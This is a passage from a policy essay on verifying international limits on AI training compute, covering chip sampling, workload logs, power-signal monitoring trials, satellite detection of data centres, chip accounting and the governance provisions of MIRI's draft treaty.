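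However, 1% of the chips is 100 at the smaller site and 2,000 at the larger one. A treaty that limits large training runs should focus on the number of chips available for a forbidden run, wherever they are. If 1,000 chips are missing, they make up 10% of the smaller site, and a sample of 29 is enough, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. They make up only 0.5% of the larger site, where inspectors need a sample of about 600.

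| Chips missing or altered | Sample for a 95% chance at a site of 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance at a site of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the site | about 300 | about 300 |
| 1,000 chips | 29 | about 600 |
| 100 chips | about 300 | about 5,900 |

A rule of checking 300 chips at every site would favour large sites, although it sounds fair. If 1,000 chips were missing, inspectors would almost certainly detect the loss at the smaller site but would have a 22% chance of missing it at the larger one. The rule would also make the smaller site's operator open ten times as many servers as necessary.

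Checking the same share of chips at every site comes closer to equal treatment. A share of 0.3% means checking 30 chips at the smaller site and 600 at the larger one, which gives roughly a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips at either. If a state instead takes 50 chips from each of twenty sites of 10,000, the chance that at least one check finds a missing chip is still about 95%, because inspectors check 30 chips at each site and 600 in total. A state with one large site and a state with twenty smaller ones would therefore get the same number of checks and the same odds of detection, though the second would have to receive twenty visits instead of one.

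The sample has to consist of individual chips from all over the site. Many servers hold eight chips, so checking every chip in four servers would be a quicker way to cover 32, but if the operator had emptied one server in ten, inspectors would have only a 34% chance of finding an empty one. The test also has to detect altered chips, and if it detects only half of them, the sample has to double. Inspectors would have to compare any gap with the repair records, because a missing chip may be away for repair and doesn't prove cheating.

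### Logs and repeated work

A count of the chips shows what a site could do. To find out what it actually did, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of methods. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

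The simplest record is the operator's activity log, which lists each job, when it ran and which chips it used. The operator can edit this log, so Baker and colleagues describe chips that would keep their own records. Each chip would run only approved system software. For every job, that software would sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced which model. The developer's code could stay encrypted while a protected part of the chip compared it with the declaration.

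Developers have released a limited version of these certificates as open-source software, but current chips may not be secure enough for a government to trust the certificates. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Nobody can repair a flaw in the hardware itself once the chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

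Inspectors can re-run a sample of the work without having to trust the operator's chips. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the first, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result is close to the second. An exact match is unlikely because the hardware introduces small random differences. In some experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

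A dishonest operator might join the records of two training runs and present them as one. Only the stretch at the join would be false. If the record has 1,000 stretches and inspectors re-run 50, they have only a 5% chance of picking that one. They would therefore also need tests that take little enough compute to run on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Another defence is to make the operator start from random weights and use the data in a random order, which makes a false record harder to prepare. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and someone may find a way around them.

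Inspectors can re-run only the work they know about, so they also have to check that the declared jobs account for all the available chip time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If its declared jobs used 6.5 million, the operator still has to explain the other 700,000, which is enough to run the whole site for almost three days.

Inspectors cannot easily tell how long a job should have taken. According to Baker and colleagues, a job can use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of an AI chip's capacity. An operator could finish a job in 15 days, declare that it took 30, and spend the other 15 on a forbidden model. Inspectors would have to estimate how fast a competent operator could have done the same work, and they might then mistake an inefficient operator for a cheat.

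### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could instead limit what the chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, describes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a group would have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. Each group could still run a finished model for customers, which is called inference, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

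This works because training moves far more data than generating text does. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of corrections at two bytes per weight is 200 gigabytes. A connection of one megabyte per second would take more than two days to carry it, and training requires thousands of such sets. A group that generated 100,000 fragments of text per second, at about four bytes each, would use less than half of that connection.

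A single group could still train a model by itself, but slowly. A run that takes 10,000 chips 100 days would take 128 equally efficient chips about 21 years.

Checking the limit exposes very little, since inspectors need to see the cables and network equipment but not the code. According to the MIRI report, minor changes to existing equipment would probably be enough. The approach is still a proposal, and better methods of distributed training could weaken it. A slow connection would hold groups back less if they could exchange corrections less often or compress them.

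The limit also restricts what the operator may do, while a count or a log only records what it does. A company could not switch a building between serving customers and training from one week to the next. This would burden states with only one or two large sites the most, because a state with many could set some aside for each purpose.

### Reading the power supply

The pattern of current an AI chip draws depends on the work it is doing. Training includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's weights, and this step changes the pattern. Two trials in 2026 tested whether an outsider could use such patterns to find hidden training.

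In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

The researchers then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise made brief updates to a small part of the model between long stretches of inference, and the software caught it only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the short dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. But the researchers wrote that rule with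 this disguise in mind, and a government could keep looking for one that nobody had thought of.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained his software to recognise only the declared work and flag anything else, so he didn't have to guess how forbidden training might be disguised. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training hidden by any of five methods. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that he inserted between periods of declared work, typically within three seconds.

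The weak point is the first recording of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own hardware. If they leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they know something is wrong. But an operator who secretly trains a model during that recording can make the monitor miss hidden training later, without causing alarms. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 recorded stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely. It still detected undisguised training, so inspectors who tested it with a known example would have thought it was working.

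False alarms would be another problem at a real site. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 200,000 monitored chips would produce more than 22,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably filter out most of them by responding only when many chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run. Neither trial tested this, since each used a single chip. Kimpson also used a very small model and did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat it.

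Each monitored chip or rack would need its own sensor in a tamper-evident case. The readings could also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover parts of a model's design, its weights and users' text.

### Reading the network

Devices on the network cables could record what chips send to one another, and inspectors could compare the recordings with the declared work. Inspectors would learn more from this than from the electric current, but it would also expose more, because the traffic can contain the model and its data. Baker and colleagues estimate that a link between servers carries about 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a device could keep only random samples. The links between individual chips are about ten times faster, and engineers would have to redesign the equipment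 around the chips to tap them. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such records that a site ran only the declared work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring only the connection between the data centre and the outside world. A device there would record the time and a hash of all traffic. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change in the data almost certainly changes the code. Inspectors would hold this record, which reveals almost nothing by itself, and could later ask the operator to show that the declared work accounts for the traffic.

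The idea works only if a hidden job has to receive instructions or send out its results. Someone could carry a finished model out on a drive, so the site would still need cameras and searches at the door. The scheme also does not establish whether the declared work obeys the rules.

### Protecting secrets

To re-run part of a training job, inspectors need its code, data and weights, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, so the state could not rig them to give false results. The state would control the room around them, block radio signals, watch the operators, and search them on the way out. The only information to leave the room would be an agreed answer, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

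That would protect the state well, but it could make a "fail" hard to dispute. The inspectors could not publish the evidence, so other governments would have to trust them or have their own experts in the room. Releasing more details would help a government defend itself but risk revealing more about its models.

The British government's AI Security Institute has tried a related method with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They ran confidential safety tests using security features built into chips. All three took part voluntarily, so the trial did not show whether the method would stop a government that wanted to cheat.

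Military work is harder to protect. Covering unrelated equipment, as under managed access, would not be enough, because a secret military job might use the same chips as a forbidden training run. An inspector can't tell the two apart without some way of checking the computation. A state could move its military work to separate chips, but inspectors would need a way to monitor those too.

Staff can reveal cheating even when the technical checks fail. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. They suggest that many employees visit the inspectors' office regularly, so that the employer can't tell which of them reported something. Both sides could agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets. Such a programme needs no new technology, and financial regulators already pay whistleblowers.

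A whistleblower programme could still fail if a government used a small, loyal team. It would probably also detect less in a country that imprisons people for leaks, because employees there would take a much greater risk by reporting. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a data centre is doing.

### How soon inspections could work

Baker and colleagues give no date. They think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

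In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that nobody could verify rules on computing in data centres today, but that inspectors could do so after five years of serious effort. This would require building simple monitoring hardware for data centres, and a data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential tests.

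The MIRI report, first published in November 2024, is more hopeful about the near term. It says verification is probably feasible for many agreements, even if governments need it very soon, provided they have the political will. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. Most other methods would take years of research, though in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor that sits beside existing AI chips.

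The reports disagree more about what governments would let inspectors see than about engineering. The MIRI report treats physical access as a substitute for technology that isn't ready. Harack and colleagues assume that states will use AI for secret military work they won't expose, and that developers will be able to spread a large training run over many small data centres. Under those conditions, inspectors need better tools before they can start. If two governments cared enough about an agreement to open their sites fully, they would not have to wait for all of those tools.

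The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some authors. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI and Oxford reports, and Miles Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report and the RAND paper.

The 2026 trials made progress on using power readings for inspection, which was mostly an idea in 2025. But they covered one chip in a laboratory, while the largest sites have hundreds of thousands of chips and belong to companies that may not want inspectors there. A useful next trial would put sensors on a few racks in a working data centre and pay a separate team to try to hide a training run from the sensors.

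Whether five years is realistic depends on how much governments and others spend. Baker and colleagues report that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on the kind of secure processor MIRI favours. That would buy about 137 H100s at $30,000 each.

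## Detecting data centres in a state that admits no inspectors

When a government keeps inspectors out, other states can still watch it from outside. Arms-control negotiators use the term national technical means for a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence services. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly and lists five methods that need no access: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. With these methods, outsiders can usually find a large data centre and estimate its power fairly well, but they can rarely learn what its chips are computing.

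| Method | What it can reveal | Main source of error | Dependence on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | The building, its cooling and its power equipment | Small sites look like ordinary buildings | None |
| Infrared images | Whether the site is running | Other industries also give off heat | None |
| Electricity records | Power use | Other customers draw power in the same way | High, because local utilities hold the records |
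| Permits, company filings and news | The owner, the planned size, sometimes the equipment | Small sites attract little attention | High, because the host decides what becomes public |
| Chip production and trade records | How many chips a country or company bought | Smuggling, resale and scrapping | Low for imports, high for chips made at home |
| Insiders and intelligence | Anything, including use | Other states can't easily check it | The host can punish informants |

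### Buildings and heat

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it takes up a lot of space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this becomes harder as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100 equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and typically has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have one. A site with 1,000 H100 equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

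In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published software that picks out data centres in satellite images. In a test, it recognised every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the test, warn that it does not establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than searching a whole country for one.

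Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace to them. Infrared satellites can record heat, which ordinary photographs don't show. The British company SatVu sells heat images that show details 3.5 metres across, by day or night, according to DataCentreNews UK. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat from chillers and substations shows when a new data centre starts operating. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim, but the physics is sound. The heat doesn't reveal which kind of computing produced it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers satellites unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

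Analysts have recently measured two large sites in China this way. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips. Satellite images showed that data centres had replaced villages. Cottier and Bye used images and public sources to estimate that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. They put its computing capacity at about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which they call the world's largest AI data centre.

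The second site, at Ulanqab in the same region, belongs to the Chinese company Envision. Al Jazeera used satellite images to follow its construction, in an investigation summarised by Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً*. The site was farmland and a small village in July 2025, and about 15 months later it held a huge complex whose first phase was running at around 200 megawatts. Envision says it designed the campus for up to a million AI processors, but satellite images can't show how many are installed.

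Neither company was hiding its site, so these studies mostly show how well outsiders can measure a data centre they already know about. Private analysts have also found sites that a government had not announced. In July 2021, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York, one discovered and publicised a field of missile silos near Hami in western China. A data centre may be harder to find, because it can be a single building in an industrial district, whereas a silo field covers a large stretch of desert.

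### From power to chips

Analysts usually start with a site's power to estimate how many chips it holds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group uses images, permits and company disclosures to model a site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is an imprecise guide. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying the true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate.

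A site's computing capacity also depends on the type of chip it uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100 equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for computing in September 2026, or about 840 H100 equivalents per megawatt. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch expects 904,000 with 395 megawatts, or about 2,290 per megawatt. An analyst who knew the site's power exactly but assumed the wrong mix of chips could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of nearly three.

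Electricity records would make data centres easier to identify. A data centre tends to draw a lot of power at a steady rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest using a site's energy use to estimate how much computation it has done, but they warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Steady demand can also come from other customers, such as cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 of these in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

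Searching for smaller sites produces more false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for a small team to investigate. But a 0.1-megawatt site uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses. If software wrongly flagged 1% of a million businesses, investigators would have 10,000 false leads.

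*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues in its notes that electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier for governments to share. This helps if the host refuses inspectors but otherwise cooperates. If it shares nothing, outsiders can still look for transmission lines in satellite images, because a very large data centre needs a power connection comparable to an aluminium smelter's.

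### Buyers, owners and insiders

Public documents can identify a data centre's owner or supplier, which satellites cannot. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, read government documents from 2024 and 2025 in the Chinese region of Xinjiang and found references to American and Taiwanese technology in several data-centre projects there. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) mapped a Chinese network of more than 250 AI data centres. Researchers can do this only while the documents stay public, and a government can easily stop publishing them.

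Chip production is harder for a host to conceal because few companies make advanced chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips. Investigators can start with TSMC's output and use customs records to trace the chips to their buyers. Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks report unusually large purchases of AI hardware.

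Chips can often be traced only as far as a trading company. C4ADS (2026) examined six months of government records for signs of chips diverted to China. It says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true number, since it counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly. It also looked at Megaspeed, reportedly Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, which bought $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* acknowledges uncertainty about both how much smuggling goes undetected and what share of the missing chips reached China.

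The American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Few other governments could do the same, because they would need access to the shipments.

These records don't normally show what a data centre is doing. Epoch knew who owned the Omaha site and could estimate its chips and power, but it still listed the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". At Horinger, Huawei's documents indicated servers that it designed mainly for training and running large models. That is a clue to the campus's purpose, but it doesn't show whether a particular model broke a limit.

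Insiders and spies can supply evidence from a state that admits no inspectors. An engineer, for example, can say which model a company trained and when. Wasil and colleagues point to an American programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their evidence about financial crime. In 2018 it awarded three people a total of $83 million for helping to expose the misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. Even if someone in a closed state took the risk of informing, other governments might not believe them. Baker and colleagues say that intelligence agencies can work without the host state's consent, but that third parties find the agencies' evidence harder to verify. Many governments would want more than an agency's word after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

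### Accounting for a million chips

Analysts can use chip accounting to check a state's declaration without finding every data centre. They add up the chips the state has imported or made, subtract those it has exported or scrapped, and compare the result with the number it declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours this method over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many smaller sites.

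Suppose analysts estimate that a state holds a million chips, of which 800,000 were imported and 200,000 were made domestically. The import figure is accurate to within 2% and the domestic figure to within 17%, so they could be off by 16,000 and 34,000 chips. If both errors go in the same direction, the total could be off by 50,000, or 5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from domestic production, so seeing the factories' records would help more than better customs data.

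If analysts estimate that a state has between 950,000 and 1,050,000 chips, a declaration of 950,000 falls within their range. The state could be leaving out 50,000 chips if it has a million, or 100,000 if it has 1,050,000. But an honest state with 950,000 chips would declare the same number, so the figures alone are not grounds for an accusation.

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. At a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. Inspectors can add cameras and seals at such plants, but not in a country that keeps them out.

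How much a gap of 50,000 chips matters depends on the agreement's limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training above a fixed number of operations, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. The assumed speed in the table is 40% of that.

| Undeclared H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
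|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 19 months |

Under the highest limit, a hidden group of chips would have to be very large to break the rule within about a year, and satellites would have a good chance of finding it if it were all in one place. Under the lowest limit, 1,000 chips could break the rule in a month, and a site of that size looks like many other buildings. A treaty therefore needs inspectors much more if its limit is strict than if it is loose, even though a strict limit may be safer if states obey it.

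Global figures leave even more room for error. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's estimates that manufacturers had made 20.2 million advanced AI chips and that 15.7 million of them had a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unexplained, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Researchers may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, since the large sites Epoch had mapped contained only about 15% of all the chips.

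### The chance of finding a hidden site

Published estimates differ, partly because they address different questions. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. If a state was hiding sites, they could not rule out one of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to conceal. They give no percentage. MIRI is more confident in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, which calls it "highly unlikely" that an illicit operation spread over many places could stay secret if investigators combined several methods. MIRI is campaigning for a treaty that depends on this being true.

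The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute before a deal with the United States without leaving unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of the group's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). The group gives the range an 80% chance of containing the true figure, assuming that China starts a year ahead and that both sides are competent. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, in a scenario where the world has far more chips than it does now, and does not account for the chance that someone finds the project later. The group says its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

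Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99% of the AI compute that matters is in large data centres that states could declare. If that is right, most of the problem is easy, but the remaining 1% would be enough for a large training run.

Combining methods improves the chance of detection, provided that they don't all fail together. Suppose that each year satellites have a 50% chance of revealing a large hidden site, trade records 40% and insiders 30%. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one method reveals the site is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 79%. A much smaller site needs less power, fewer purchases and fewer staff, so each method is less likely to reveal it. The chances might then be 5%, 10% and 10%, for a combined chance of only 23%.

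With these invented numbers, if other governments initially put the chance of a hidden large site at 10%, a year of searching without finding one should lower their estimate to about 2%. For the small site, it should fall only to about 8%.

### Unequal sensors

The United States, China and Russia have far better spy satellites than most other countries, and they decide where to point them and whom to tell. The United States did not tell the IAEA about the bombed Syrian reactor until seven months after the attack. The rules can therefore be applied selectively before anyone requests an inspection, because a powerful state that finds an undeclared data centre in an ally's territory can keep quiet, and other governments may never learn that it knew.

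Commercial satellites reduce this inequality but do not remove it. Since 1996 American law has barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sellers. Regulators interpreted this as a limit of two metres until 2020, when they lowered it to 40 centimetres. In March 2025 the United States briefly cut Ukraine off from commercial images it had been supplying. A small country that relied on American images to monitor an AI agreement could lose them during a dispute with the United States, when it would need them most. Good analysis can also be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that existing lists of data centres vary in completeness and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

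Washington has another advantage because American companies operate almost half, by value, of all data-centre projects outside the United States. Weijers, Veld and Baker see this as leverage in governing AI internationally. The companies' role could also give American officials access to records that the host state's other partners never see.

However, the openness of the United States puts it at a disadvantage in one respect. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and American permits, court files and local newspapers make them unusually easy to study. Suppose an open state and a closed one each have ten undeclared sites, and researchers find eight in the first and three in the second. The open state would look like the worse offender, although both had cheated equally. A government that expected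 this might publish less, and outsiders would then have to rely more on satellites and spies.

China can fairly object that American agencies watch it by satellite and release only what suits them. American companies can fairly object that a Chinese analyst can learn more from a county planning office in Texas than an American could learn from an equivalent office in China. A better measure of even scrutiny than the number of accusations is whether a site of the same size would have a similar chance of discovery in either country. That measure would have to include how much each government publishes.

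### Shared images and a common analysis centre

An international centre could make satellite monitoring more even by examining every country's territory in the same way. It could start with free images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, which are sharp enough to show a large new building. Epoch AI has used these images to follow construction at New Carlisle and at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The centre would then buy sharper images of any possible data centre above 10 megawatts, wherever it was, and have analysts from several countries separately assess each one.

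France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the United Nations in 1978, and a UN group of experts found it feasible three years later. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed it, and nobody set it up. Almost no other country had monitoring satellites then, so only those two had much to lose from sharing images. Today such an agency could buy most of its images from companies, and the EU's satellite centre near Madrid already analyses images for European governments.

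Buying images from both Chinese and Western companies would still be difficult. China's largest commercial satellite network, Jilin-1, belongs to Chang Guang, which the US State Department sanctioned in May 2026. According to More's *Nvidia chips trained Chinese satellite AI linked to Iran's attacks*, the department accused the company of supplying images that helped Iran attack American forces. The centre might find it hard to pay a sanctioned supplier. If the centre used only American and European images, China would have reason to doubt its neutrality.

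The Chang Guang case also shows why some governments would dislike a public map of their data centres, since an image that identifies a site can help someone bomb it. The centre could give all members its conclusions and share exact coordinates only with a smaller group, but the other members would have to accept some of the evidence on trust. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that better analysis worsens this trade-off, because the same software that improves detection lets analysts infer more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

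States with large intelligence agencies would still know things that the centre did not, and would pass on tips when it suited them. The centre could limit this bias by checking each tip against its own images and publishing how many tips each member had supplied and about which states. If 45 of 50 tips came from one government and concerned its main rival, the other members could at least see the pattern, though not the tips that government had withheld.

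## Proposed AI treaties and the talks so far

Researchers have written the detailed plans for a treaty on AI compute. The most complete is a draft that MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban large training runs everywhere, including in the United States and China, but give those two governments control of the inspections. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, but they have not announced any provision for inspections.

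### Which chips a state would declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes giving each party 120 days to bring its "covered chip clusters" into declared facilities. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three eight-chip servers in one university building would count. Large data centres could stay where they are under the same owners, but a university might have to move its servers into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

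The state would then send the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where they exist. It would update the register at least every 90 days, announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the inspectorate certified their destruction, so an owner could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

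The threshold of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The duty to declare thus starts at clusters about 600 times smaller than the 10,000-chip sites that outsiders can expect to find, and MIRI concedes in its notes that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate. To find the smaller clusters, inspectors would depend largely on informants, sales records and the host government's police. These sources could work against a company hiding chips from its government, but much less well against a government hiding its own.

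The threshold might also have to keep falling. According to the draft, better methods have cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third each year. If that continued, an equivalent threshold would be about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years, and inspectors would soon have to check personal computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers to check that they were complying. This is a heavy restriction to impose to keep inspections feasible, and compliance would be harder to verify than the number of chips.

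### Who inspects and who decides

An Executive Council would supervise the inspectorate. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could later admit others. The Council could act only if all its members agreed, and each member could veto the inspectorate's decisions.

Many of the inspectors would be national officials. Before starting a training run between the two limits, a developer would have to submit its code and data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. Each of these governments could therefore block its main rival's runs. Either could also block runs in France, which would have no veto over American or Chinese runs.

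The inspectorate would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. It could also ask for checkpoints of a model in training, so the two governments might get copies of other countries' models that compete with those of their own companies. The IAEA, by contrast, must not share what it learns in one state with others, and the UN stopped borrowing inspectors from governments after the spying in Iraq.

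| Provision of the MIRI draft | United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Must obey the training limits and declare chips | Yes | Yes |
| Can refuse another state's training run above 10²² operations | Yes | No |
| Can veto a challenge inspection at home | Yes | No |
| Can block a finding that they broke the treaty | Yes | No |
| Automatically receive all inspection data | Yes | No |
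| Must pay for the regular budget | Yes | No |

The MIRI draft gives states nearly equal duties but unequal votes. It binds the two most powerful AI states, whereas the NPT exempts five powerful states from its main prohibition, but it also lets those two states judge their own cases.

MIRI defends the Council on the grounds that it reflects where power over AI lies and that a small body can react quickly. An agreement without the United States or China would achieve little, and neither would trust the other without strong rights to check its compliance. That is a reason to give each a say over inspections of the other, but it doesn't explain why either needs a vote on inspections of itself.

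### Switching chips off

Inspectors would monitor declared chips continuously, using cameras, power readings and other methods for checking a data centre. If the inspectorate decided these methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

Under the MIRI draft, owners would have to shut down chips that inspectors can't verify, whereas the IAEA withholds its conclusion when it can't verify a state's nuclear material, and the reactors keep running. Most of the technical methods for verifying chips are years from being ready, so a strict inspectorate might shut down much of the world's AI computing soon after the treaty took effect. MIRI accepts this in its notes, and expects that chips would need either permanent on-site inspectors or a shutdown until the technology matures. A Council member could apparently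 veto an order to switch off its own chips, but Brazil or Japan could not.

The draft treaty would also vary checks by site. A data centre that had trained leading models might get more scrutiny because it could do so again, which is a reasonable ground for unequal treatment. Military and intelligence sites might get more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. MIRI argues that this would make the treaty easier to accept, but concedes that some states might consider it unfair.

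Secrecy is a weaker reason for different treatment, because governments decide for themselves what to classify. According to MIRI's notes, owners could also probably bypass today's remote monitoring. The least reliable checks would then be used most at the sites where a government could most easily hide forbidden work.

### Raising a suspicion

A party that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the time the chemical treaty allows. The accuser could also ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council approved it, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

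The draft's procedure is in some ways stronger than the chemical one, under which a host can delay entry for five days and inspectors may not search people. It also suits AI, where an operator can delete its logs in minutes, because an undeclared cluster is a breach whatever it has been computing. Inspectors who found 5,000 undeclared chips would not have to work out what the chips had been doing.

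The MIRI draft's voting rule undoes much of this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only a large majority can stop a challenge inspection, and the accused state has no vote. In the MIRI draft, either China or the United States could stop an inspection, including one on its own territory. If China vetoed an American request to inspect a Chinese site, the United States would learn about as much as if China had refused inspectors entry. Either country could also protect an ally this way, while a state that neither wanted to protect would have to admit inspectors.

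The simplest fix would be to bar the accused state from voting. With two members, each could then demand inspections of the other, up to the draft's limit of 20 a year in any one state. Like the chemical treaty's flat ceiling, that limit would favour the largest countries. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors, and could cause delay by objecting to most of the candidates.

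The draft's article on challenge inspections sets no separate penalty for refusing one. A refusal would presumably go to the Council, which could order more monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The Council would need a unanimous vote to find a violation, so either founding member could block a finding against itself.

### States that stay outside

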